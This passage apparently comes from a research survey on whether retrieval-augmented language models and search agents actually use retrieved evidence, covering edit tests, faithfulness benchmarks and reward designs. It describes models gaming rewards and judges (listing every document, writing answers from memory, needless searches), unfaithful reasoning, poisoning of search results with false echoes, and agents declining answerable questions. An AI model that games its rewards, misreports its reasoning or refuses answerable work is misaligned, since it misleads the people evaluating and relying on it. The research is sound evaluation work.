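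The position of an edit also affects the result. Across the 15 systems that Zhou and colleagues tested on TriviaQA under the strict instruction, models adopted the false answer an average of 37.0% of the time when it came near the end of the passage and 30.3% when it came in the middle. Some models that keep an old answer may simply have missed the changed sentence.

Scoring adds a smaller error. Zhou and colleagues compared their string-matching program with human judgments on 450 outputs and found 94.2% agreement. Most of the 26 disagreements involved alternative names for the answer, formatting or hedged replies. They sampled equal numbers from each category, so the error rate over all outputs could differ.

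### Comparing two models' bypass rates

Directly comparing two models' bypass rates can be misleading because each rate covers a different set of questions, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

Suppose the team tests a second model that correctly answers the same 400 questions and 100 more. After the edits, it keeps its old answer on the same 80 of the shared questions and on 60 of the extra ones. Its bypass rate is 140/500, or 28%, compared with 20% for the first model. Both models have a 20% rate on the shared questions, and the second looks worse only because its rate also includes the extra 100, where it relies heavily on memory.

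The team should report both models' rates on the shared questions and each model's rate on its full set. The shared rate alone would leave out the 60 extra failures, which users of the second model would still encounter.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Deleting passages can show whether evidence is necessary or sufficient for the model's answer. A passage is necessary if removing it changes the answer. A set of passages is sufficient if the model still answers correctly with only that set. Both definitions describe the model's behavior, so a set can be sufficient without supporting the answer. For example, if the model has memorized the number of Alabama's districts, the empty set is sufficient for that question and no passage is necessary.

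Tests of this kind predate current language models. *ERASER* (2019) introduced a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting text. It scored a model's chosen snippets on how well they matched those marks and, separately, on "faithfulness", meaning whether the model's prediction depended on the snippets. It also called for more research on how to measure faithfulness.

One difficulty is duplicate evidence, which also left many passages without a label in Asai and colleagues' leave-one-out test. Removing all the supporting passages together solves this, but requires finding them all first.

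Hiding passages can also create a shortcut the model didn't use before. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, trained small language models on artificial lookup tasks for which the exact evidence was known. In the multi-hop task, the question named one record, which pointed to a second, which pointed to a third containing the answer. Allchin then blocked the model's attention to chosen records and checked whether the answer changed.

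When the model had the full input, all three records mattered, and hiding one changed the answer 64% to 95% of the time, depending on the training run. But when Allchin searched for the smallest set of records that preserved a correct answer, the sets averaged about one and a half records, and 86% to 100% of them were smaller than the full chain. With only the last record visible, the model often copied the only value it could see.

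The same thing could happen with the Billy Giles question. A model that receives only the passage on Northern Ireland's currency may answer "pound sterling" because no other currency appears, even if it follows the whole chain when given all the passages. The single-passage run would then make the model look as if it relied on a shortcut. Editing the passage wouldn't help. Allchin points out that changing the answer rules out memory but not copying, and if the passage said "krone", the model could copy that too.

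The solution is to keep other passages with competing answers of the same type, so that only the chain identifies the right one. Allchin's models had about 10 million parameters, and the experiment doesn't show how often large language models behave this way on ordinary text. But the copying rule is simple, and any test that removes most of the input makes it easier to use.

### Runs with and without documents

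A closed-book score is more useful beside a score with gold evidence alone. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, recommends running the same questions under four conditions: with no evidence, with all the documents, with the retrieved passages, and with only the gold evidence. If $S_{no}$ is the score with no evidence, $S_{gold}$ the score with gold evidence alone and $S_c$ the score in the condition of interest, the share of the possible benefit that the model obtains is

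$$\frac{S_c - S_{no}}{S_{gold} - S_{no}}$$

Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with documents. Without documents, the first scores 0.10 and the second scores 0.50. If both would score 0.70 with gold evidence, the first system gets 83% of the possible gain from documents and the second gets 50%.

The ratio is meaningless when gold evidence doesn't improve the score, as can happen with questions the model has memorized. It can also exceed 1, because the full documents may contain useful sentences that the annotators left out. It is an average over answer scores, so a reader that copies "seven" from the food-tax passage would still raise it.

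Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, compared three ways of answering. In the strict mode, the model had to use only the retrieved passages and decline if they didn't support an answer. In the soft mode, it could add its own knowledge to the passages. In the document-free mode, it had only the question. They broke 3,000 HotpotQA questions and 1,500 medical questions into smaller ones, which they call facets, and had the model combine its facet answers into a final answer. The table gives F1 for the HotpotQA questions labeled hard.

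| Model | Strict | Soft | Document-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 57.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1 | 60.9 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 29.6 | 19.5 |

All three models did worse in the strict mode than with no documents. This doesn't necessarily mean that they read badly, because the strict mode gives a model zero for declining to answer, even when the passages don't contain the answer. The soft scores suggest that the documents helped, as long as the model could fill the gaps from memory.

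Elchafei and colleagues also sorted the facets into five categories. They labeled a facet "overridden" if the retriever found relevant evidence and the strict mode failed, but the soft or document-free mode succeeded. This category covered 42.3% of HotpotQA facets and 28.4% of medical ones. The retriever found nothing relevant for only 5.8% and 7.0%. They conclude that models ignore good evidence far more often than retrievers fail to find it.

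Their own example casts doubt on that reading. It asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy, and the answer is Billy Vessels. For the facet about who played in the game, the best passage had a high similarity score of 0.82, but a second program, which checks whether a text supports a claim, gave the answer a score of zero. The model declined to answer in the strict mode and named Vessels in the other two. If the passages contained no evidence that Vessels played, the model was right to decline and had no evidence to override. The 42.3% is better read as the share of facets where the model failed with the passages alone but succeeded with help from its own knowledge. Some of those passages will have contained the answer, and others will only have discussed the subject.

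The facets also reveal information that the model would otherwise have to find. For HotpotQA, Elchafei and colleagues turned the gold supporting sentences into questions. One facet in this example was "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?", and a model can answer yes to that without identifying anyone.

### Edits that call for different responses

A model that changes its answer after an edit may be following the evidence, or it may be unstable and do so after any edit. Telling these apart requires both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't. Meng and colleagues used six types of edit, with 300 pairs of original and edited texts for each, and tested them on eight trained copies of a search agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model.

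| Edit | Correct response | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the evidence | Keep the answer | 92.2% |
| Insert irrelevant text | Keep the answer | 93.8% |
| Delete needed evidence | Use other support, or say the evidence is insufficient | 74.8% |
| Change a value | Give the new answer | 71.0% |
| Change a relation | Follow the new relation | 69.4% |
| Change the scope of a statement | Follow the new scope | 62.3% |

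The agent was fairly stable on edits that kept the meaning the same, so general instability can't explain most of its failures on the other edits. The failure rate of about 25% after deletions is more striking because the agent's training reward required complete evidence as well as a correct answer.

Failing a check doesn't always mean the agent used a shortcut. In one scope edit, the text says that not all six sensors passed a test. The agent concluded that some had passed, which doesn't follow, since all six could have failed. It had read the edited sentence but reasoned badly about it.

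*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) is a small test of this kind, with 40 SQuAD questions and four versions of the evidence for each. The model should answer and cite its source when the supporting evidence is present, do the same when irrelevant passages surround that evidence, decline when it is missing, and report a conflict when another passage contradicts it. The model fully succeeds on a question only if it handles all four versions correctly.

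Qwen2.5-7B had the same answer accuracy, 73.8%, with a plain prompt and a longer one that told it to classify the evidence first. But it handled all four versions correctly for 50% of questions with the plain prompt and only 15% with the longer one. With the longer prompt, it correctly declined on 8 of the 40 questions whose support was missing. On most of the others, it reported a conflict that didn't exist, so relying on memory wasn't the main problem there. A score based only on whether the model declined would not have revealed these false conflicts.

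With 40 questions, a rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. That is too wide to rank similar models, but the gap between the prompts was large enough to be clear. The test was also cheap, with two volunteers reviewing all 160 examples and Gemini 3.5 Flash costing about 56 cents to run on both prompts.

### Citations and written reasoning

When a model names its evidence, a program can compare it with the gold evidence. Meng and colleagues' agent gave the exact answer to 54.4% of MuSiQue questions, but it gave both the exact answer and the exact set of evidence for only 36.8%. Of the difference of about 17.6 points, 9.4 come from questions where the agent left out a needed passage, 4.1 from questions where it named all the gold passages plus some extra ones, and 4.1 from questions where it named a wrong passage in some other way. The extra passages don't suggest that the agent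 lacked the evidence.

Longer answers need two citation scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany, and citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. On a set of questions with long answers, the agent scored 83.4% on precision and 73.5% on recall. Either score alone can mislead. For example, a model can raise its precision by citing only its safest claims. Even a model whose citations are perfect may still have answered from memory.

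Written reasoning offers more detail. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collected step-by-step reasoning from ten models on two multi-hop datasets and two sets of logic exam questions. It counts a step as unfaithful if the step contradicts the supplied text or makes a claim the text doesn't support. Human annotators labeled all 2,044 steps in a test set of 437 traces, each containing a model's full reasoning on one question.

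Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. For multi-hop questions, the figure was 51.6%. Both figures are shares of the flawed traces, so they don't show how many correct answers have flawed reasoning. Pham and colleagues chose the test traces because language-model judges had disagreed about them, so the set doesn't represent ordinary outputs.

Some of these steps may be true. If a model writes that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that isn't in any passage, the step counts as unfaithful because it brings in outside knowledge. This is an error if the model was told to use only the documents, but it may be harmless to a user who just wants to know the currency.

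People can't read every trace, so a team would normally use a language model as the judge. The best judge on this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 81.5 at labeling steps as faithful or unfaithful, and GPT-5.4 reached 78.5. The test set contains unusually difficult cases, so judges should do better on routine ones. But a team using a judge to compare two systems could mistake a difference in the judge's errors for a difference in the systems' reasoning.

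Pham and colleagues also measured how an answer-only reward affects written reasoning. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning, using the F1 score of the final answer as the reward, and had two other models judge what share of the reasoning steps were faithful. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, F1 on multi-hop questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while the faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6 with one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 with the other. Faithfulness rose slightly in the 4-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers also improved, but faithfulness fell by about one to two points.

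### Dependence on evidence and internal reasoning

If editing passage A changes the answer from "seven" to "six", the answer depends on passage A, but the model may have copied the number closest to "Alabama". Adding a passage with a different number near "Alabama" would test for that shortcut, but the model could be using others. More varied tests can rule out more shortcuts, but they don't show the computation directly.

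Xia, Allchin, and Zhou and colleagues all limit their claims in this way. Allchin uses "causal" to mean that the answer changes when the model can't attend to a record, and doesn't claim to have recovered the steps of the model's computation.

Attention scores are a poor guide to what the answer depends on. In another of Allchin's tasks, the input gave several values for the same item, and only the latest was correct. All five small trained models put substantial attention on an outdated value in every example. Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary pretrained model, answered 99% of similar questions correctly, yet on about half of them it put more attention on an outdated record than on the current one.

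Checking written reasoning has a similar limit. Pham and colleagues distinguish context faithfulness (whether the supplied text supports each step) from process faithfulness (whether the steps reflect how the model reached its answer). Their benchmark measures only context faithfulness, so a model that remembers "pound sterling" could still score full marks by writing a supported chain. Changing Giles's place of death in the passages would better test whether the answer depends on the chain.

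### Where to start with little annotation

A team without gold evidence can start with checks that need no labels, then use the results to choose which questions a person should review.

1. Run all the test questions closed-book and save the retrieved passages from the normal run. Questions that the model answers correctly only with documents are the best candidates for showing that it uses them. Those it answers both ways need an edit before they show anything.
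2. Read about 50 correct answers with their passages, drawn from both groups, and record whether the passages support the answer. Comparing this with answer-string recall gives a first estimate of how many matches are spurious.
3. Choose about 100 questions for which a person has confirmed the support, and write an answer-changing edit and a paraphrase for each. A language model can draft them, but a person should check that the old answer is gone. With 100 questions, a bypass rate of 20% has an interval of about 12% to 28%, which is enough to detect a serious problem.
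4. On the same questions, delete the evidence and, separately, add irrelevant passages. For multi-hop questions, remove one supporting passage at a time and keep passages with competing answers in the input.
5. Check the citations on these questions by hand. Use a language model to judge reasoning steps only after comparing its labels with a person's on a sample, because its mistakes are otherwise hard to distinguish from the system's.

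## What can be added to answer labels to discourage shortcuts?

Earlier sections described evidentiality labels for passages, credit for individual searches, and training on paired documents. Researchers have tried four other additions to answer labels. Each gives the model a new target that it may reach by another shortcut.

| Addition | What it needs besides answers | Shortcut it may invite |
|---|---|---|
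| Reward for a contrast between having and lacking the evidence | Extra scoring by a model and, for one method, a database of linked facts | Depending on any retrieved text, relevant or not |
| Altered search environment | Known evidence for each question, and generated false claims | Declining too often, or recognizing the style of the fake passages |
| Reward for grounded reasoning | Gold evidence and a language-model judge, or just a string match | Writing whatever the judge or the string match accepts |
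| A few demonstrations or easier examples | A few worked searches, and known evidence | Collecting passages without using them |

### Contrasting evidence with its absence

If a search agent uses a passage, hiding that passage should change what it does next. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, turn this idea into a training method called CIPO. After each search, the program takes the reasoning and the query that the agent wrote next and computes their probability twice. The agent can attend to the retrieved text in one calculation but not in the other. If the next step *a* has *m* tokens, *h* is the earlier text and *E* is the retrieved text, the score is

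$$s = \frac{1}{m}\left[\log p(a \mid h, E) - \log p(a \mid h, E \text{ hidden})\right]$$

Suppose an agent working on the Billy Giles question retrieves the passage about Belfast and then searches for the country Belfast is in. If the typical token of that step has a probability of 0.6 with the passage visible and 0.2 with it hidden, the score is log 3, or about 1.10. If the agent had assumed the answer and would have written the same query without the passage, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero. CIPO puts these scores and the reward for the final answer on a common scale and adds them. It needs no evidence labels, and the extra calculation lengthened each training step by only 5% to 9%.

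The score measures dependence on the retrieved text, whether or not that text is evidence. A step that repeats "seven" from the food-tax passage could score as well as one that uses the passage on districts. The ablation shows the problem. This table gives the percentage of a 7-billion-parameter model's attempts whose reasoning appeared to rely on each kind of text.

| Reward | Relied on supporting evidence | Relied on irrelevant text | Average F1 |
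|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Contrast and final answer | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

In CIPO, the answer label helps discourage reliance on irrelevant text, because relying on it tends to produce wrong answers. Evidence labels would have added little. With a 3-billion-parameter model, a version of CIPO that hid only the passages known to support the answer scored 44.8, while ordinary CIPO scored 45.6.

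The gain over answer-only training is harder to determine. Guo and colleagues report an F1 of 37.2 for an answer-only agent, but its scores are identical to those of their Search-R1 baseline on every dataset. Another agent, which they trained with GRPO and presumably the same outcome reward, scored 42.9. The improvement is probably closer to 7.5 points than to 13.

They also had GPT-5.5 judge whether each attempt drew mainly on the retrieved evidence or on what the model already knew. It judged that 70.2% of CIPO's correct answers drew mainly on the evidence, compared with 59.4% for IGPO, which rewards searches that make the correct answer more probable. This measures evidence use only indirectly, because the judge reads what the agent wrote, and nobody edited the passages to see whether the answers changed to match. Like credit for individual searches, CIPO does not address guessing without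 searching.

### Choosing questions that need the evidence

A similar contrast can improve the training questions. In some recent systems, one language model writes questions and a search agent trains on them, so no human question-answer pairs are needed. One such system, Dr. Zero, rewards the question writer when the agent finds its questions difficult. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, reproduced Dr. Zero and found that difficulty was a poor guide to whether a question needed several passages. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the writer produced nearly all of its supposedly multi-hop questions without searching, and 96.4% of the answers were already in the passage it started from. For example, one question labelled as four-hop asks on which beach an Australian battalion landed, and the starting passage says it landed on Red Beach.

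Dr. Free gives the writer a chain of linked facts from the database Wikidata, with a Wikipedia passage for each entity. It then compares how probable the answer is under the full set of passages and under several shortcut contexts. Let *L*(*c*) be the average log-probability per token that a model gives the right answer when it reads the question with text *c*. The margin is

$$g = L(\text{all passages}) - \max_{b \in B} L(b)$$

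The set *B* consists of an empty text, the starting passage, the results of a single search, and each passage in the chain by itself. The writer's reward is $3\tanh(g/3)$ if the margin is positive and zero if it is negative. The following figures for the Giles question are invented, with log-probabilities converted to typical probabilities per token.

| Text supplied | Probability of "pound sterling" |
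|---|---|
| All three passages | 0.90 |
| None | 0.30 |
| Starting passage, on Giles | 0.35 |
| Results of one search | 0.40 |
| Passage on Belfast | 0.50 |
| Passage on Northern Ireland | 0.60 |

The passage on Northern Ireland is the strongest shortcut, so the margin is log(0.90/0.60), or 0.41, and the reward is about 0.40. Comparing with the closed-book case alone would have given a margin of 1.10 and made the question look much better. If the Northern Ireland passage alone raised the probability to 0.95, the margin would be −0.05 and the reward zero. For a real question whose answer was the Macquarie River, adding the single-passage comparisons likewise made the margin negative, lowering it from +9.75 to −0.12.

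Qian and colleagues audited 100 questions from each of three methods by asking GPT-4o to answer them from shortcut contexts. The middle column is for a writer that received the same kind of fact chains but was rewarded for difficulty.

| Text GPT-4o received | Dr. Zero | Fact chains, difficulty reward | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| Starting passage | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| Results of one search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
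| Any one passage | 88% | 51% | 5% |

The percentages are the shares of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. Dr. Free's questions clearly resist these shortcuts better. Agents trained on them also scored higher, averaging 37.5% exact match over seven datasets with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.3% for the difficulty reward on fact chains. But neither the audit of the questions nor the accuracy of the answers shows whether the trained agent uses what it retrieves. The agent also still learns from an outcome reward.

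The margin also misses some shortcuts. For a three-hop question, *B* contains no pairs of passages, so the reward wouldn't detect that the passages on Belfast and Northern Ireland are enough to answer it without the one on Giles. It may also reject good questions, because a model with a single passage may guess the answer by naming the only currency in it.

The writer can also adapt to the particular model that does the scoring. Dr. Free normally replaces that model with the latest version of the agent after each round. When Qian and colleagues kept the original scoring model for a second round, the agent's reward rose on training questions but fell from 0.36 to 0.24 on validation questions. With the updated scoring model, validation reward stayed at about 0.37.

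### Changing what the search engine returns

On the web, many pages may repeat a claim while only one contains the original evidence. An agent trained on an ordinary corpus has little reason to learn to tell the original from the repeats. *EchoSpec* tests what happens when the corpus contains several paraphrased copies ("echoes") of a false claim. For the Giles question, these might be short pages saying that people there use the euro. The real evidence stays in the corpus, and each search returns three passages.

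Eight echoes made the agents and untrained models switch to the false answer on 58% to 73% of questions they had previously answered correctly. Search-R1 switched on 66%, compared with 61% for the model it started from. The main cause seems to be that the echoes fill the search results. In tests of three agents, the share of attempts that retrieved the real evidence fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. With eight echoes, agents switched in 25% to 34% of the attempts that retrieved the evidence and 70% to 85% of those that didn't. Some of that difference may arise because agents find evidence more often on easier questions.

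Search-R1 also stopped searching earlier when echoes were added, averaging 1.89 searches with eight false echoes and 1.91 with eight true ones, compared with 2.49 on the unaltered corpus. It apparently stopped once a passage stated an answer, which an outcome reward encourages when most such passages are right. Training with this kind of reward also cut refusals on questions whose evidence had been deleted from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

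*EchoSpec* trains agents on altered corpora for which the right response is known. Duplicating the evidence or adding echoes of a true or false claim should leave the answer unchanged. Rewriting the evidence should change the answer, and deleting the evidence should make the agent decline to give one. The true and false echoes have the same wording apart from the answer, so their style doesn't reveal which are false.

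Training has two stages. First, the agent imitates searches by a larger model, which received a list of the articles it needed. Then it trains by reinforcement with these rewards, along with a bonus for finding the relevant articles:

- 1 for a right answer after retrieving the evidence, or for declining when the evidence is missing,
- 0.25 for a right answer without the evidence,
- 0 for declining when the evidence is available,
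- −0.1 for anything else.

If the agent has the evidence and is right with probability *p*, answering earns an average reward of *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*). Answering is therefore better than declining when *p* is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Without the evidence, the threshold is 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. Both figures assume that the corpus contains the evidence. With an ordinary exact-match reward, answering is better than declining whenever *p* is above zero.

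Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would cancel the size of the penalty in some groups. If three of five rollouts are wrong and two decline, the advantages are −0.73 and +1.10 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 10. The training method leaves out this division because, with it, agents soon declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions.

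The table compares three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The answer-only version here declined even less often than the 3% to 14% above.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on answers only | Trained with EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the false answer, eight echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Retrieved the real evidence, eight echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Correct, eight echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
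| Declined, evidence deleted | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |

These tests measure both the agent's accuracy and how it responds to evidence. The improvement under echoes is large, but the agent still misses the real evidence about three-quarters of the time, and it declines less often than the untrained model when the evidence is gone. It also declines 27.8% of questions whose evidence is intact, so the higher refusal rate reflects general caution more than an ability to notice missing evidence. On seven ordinary datasets, it was right on 47.1% of the questions it attempted, compared with 37.2% for answer-only training, but its exact match over all questions was slightly lower (34.9% compared with 36.5%).

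The trained agent's least favorable result came when the evidence itself was edited, the change most like those in earlier sections. It gave the new answer to 13.5% of questions in one test set and 16.9% in the other, compared with 15.0% and 19.3% for Search-R1, which learned from answers alone. *EchoSpec* attributes its agent's lower scores partly to cases where the agent declined because the edited passage conflicted with its memory.

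The agent may also have learned to recognize the echoes it trained on. With eight echoes, it switched answers on 19.0% of questions when the echoes came from the language model that wrote the training echoes, and on 38.8% when they came from a different one. It was also less likely to accept true echoes. With eight true echoes, its accuracy on the first test set was 44.2%, compared with 51.7% for the untrained model. This may be reasonable caution about unsupported claims, but it would lower accuracy wherever repeated claims are usually right.

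### Rewarding grounded reasoning

A reward can also cover the explanation that comes with an answer. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a method for training a reader model that receives a fixed set of documents and writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. CRAFT uses two kinds of reward.

A program computes the deterministic rewards, which cover the format, an exact match with the answer, and the list of documents. The list earns 1 if it matches the gold evidence exactly, 0.5 if it includes at least one gold document, and 0 otherwise. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, provides the other reward by making four yes-or-no checks:

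- whether the reasoning follows the plan,
- whether it cites only the listed documents,
- whether the answer follows from the reasoning,
- whether the cited documents support its claims.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. Faithfulness is the share of responses that the same judge considered consistent and supported overall.

| Training | MuSiQue, exact match | MuSiQue, faithfulness | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, faithfulness |
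|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 58.5% | 56.5% | 83.3% |
| Deterministic rewards | 51.5% | 82.0% | 62.5% | 94.8% |
| Deterministic and judge rewards | 53.1% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 96.3% |

Training for faithfulness didn't reduce accuracy, but nearly all of the improvement came without the judge's reward. Across four response formats and three datasets, that reward added an average of about 1.9 points to faithfulness and 1.8 to exact match.

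The deterministic rewards in the table require gold evidence for the training questions. Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler response with only reasoning and an answer, using deterministic rewards for just the format and the answer. Faithfulness rose from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and fell from 93.7% to 93.0% on HotpotQA. An answer reward therefore doesn't necessarily make written reasoning less faithful, although it did in the smallest model that Pham and colleagues trained.

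These rewards have loopholes. A response that lists every document always earns at least half of the citation reward. The judge also makes mistakes. On 500 MuSiQue responses, it agreed with human annotators on 93% of decisions, averaged over the four checks, but it passed 25 of the 108 responses whose claims the annotators considered unsupported. Training could push a model toward the kinds of unsupported claims that the judge misses, and the faithfulness scores wouldn't reveal this because the same judge produced them. Liu and colleagues don't claim that a faithful explanation shows how the model reached its answer.

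*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler evidence reward. Its search agent writes notes on the relevant evidence after each search. When the final answer earns nothing, the agent still gets 0.2 if its notes contain the correct answer string. This needs no judge and no labels beyond the answer, but it checks only the agent's own notes. An agent would get the reward for writing "pound sterling" from memory, whatever the passages contained, or for listing several currencies. Notes on the food-tax passage would also count if they included the word "seven".

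Like the retrieval bonus in the follow-up to Search-R1, this reward applies only after a wrong answer, so it doesn't discourage correct guesses. An agent gets a separate bonus of 0.1 if it searches and its answer is at least partly right. An agent that can answer without searching can still get this bonus by running an unnecessary search.

In a 3-billion-parameter model, the notes reward raised average exact match from 36.5% to 37.3%. Removing the notes altogether gave 36.9%. Zhong and colleagues report only exact match and the number of searches, so their results show slightly better accuracy but don't show whether the reward affected grounding.

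### Demonstrations and easier examples

Training can also begin with easier examples. RAG-RL trains a reader this way, starting with few distractor passages and adding more later. This requires knowing which passages contain the evidence. The easy examples also let the reader succeed by copying the only number or name of the right type. Later examples discourage this shortcut only if they include competing answers, such as a passage on Georgia's 14 districts.

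Search agents have a different problem early in training, because a small model may almost never complete a multi-hop search. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with few attempts per question. Under these conditions, agents that learned mainly from outcomes often stopped searching and answered from memory. Their method, DAVID-GRPO, starts with four successful searches by an expert system. For the first 50 training steps, each group of rollouts includes one of these searches along with the agent's own attempts. If the expert search is the only success in a group of five, it gets the same large advantage (+1.79) that a lone lucky guess would.

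After that, half of the reward depends on the answer and half on the share of required documents that the agent retrieved. No one has to label the required documents by hand, because the researchers built each question from a chain of linked Wikipedia articles. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept those that appeared to need the whole chain. When the best attempt in a group is incomplete, the program also restarts it from the last search that found new evidence.

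The 1.5-billion-parameter agent averaged 22.6% exact match over six datasets, compared with 11.9% for the best alternative with the same number of attempts. A version that used HotpotQA's evidence labels scored 22.0%, so the automatically built evidence worked about as well as those labels. Without the four demonstrations, the agent scored zero on every dataset. Adding the demonstrations to other training methods raised the best score among them to 20.4%, so much of the agent's advantage came from the demonstrations.

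Half of the reward doesn't depend on using the evidence. An agent that retrieves every required document and answers wrongly earns 0.5, the same as one that guesses correctly without searching. Han and colleagues found that on HotpotQA, the version with evidence labels retrieved all the required documents for 31.6% of questions, compared with 13.8% for the next best agent. This shows better retrieval, but an agent can retrieve a document and ignore it. Accuracy also doesn't reliably show whether an agent used the evidence. The agent with the second-best retrieval answered 11.9% of questions correctly, fewer than the 12.9% answered correctly by an agent that never searched.

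Questions about events after the models' training data ended provide stronger evidence that the agent used what it found. DAVID-GRPO answered 36.9% of these correctly, compared with 16.7% for the best alternative, and memory is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some answers must still have been guessable, because the agent that never searched got 11.7% right.
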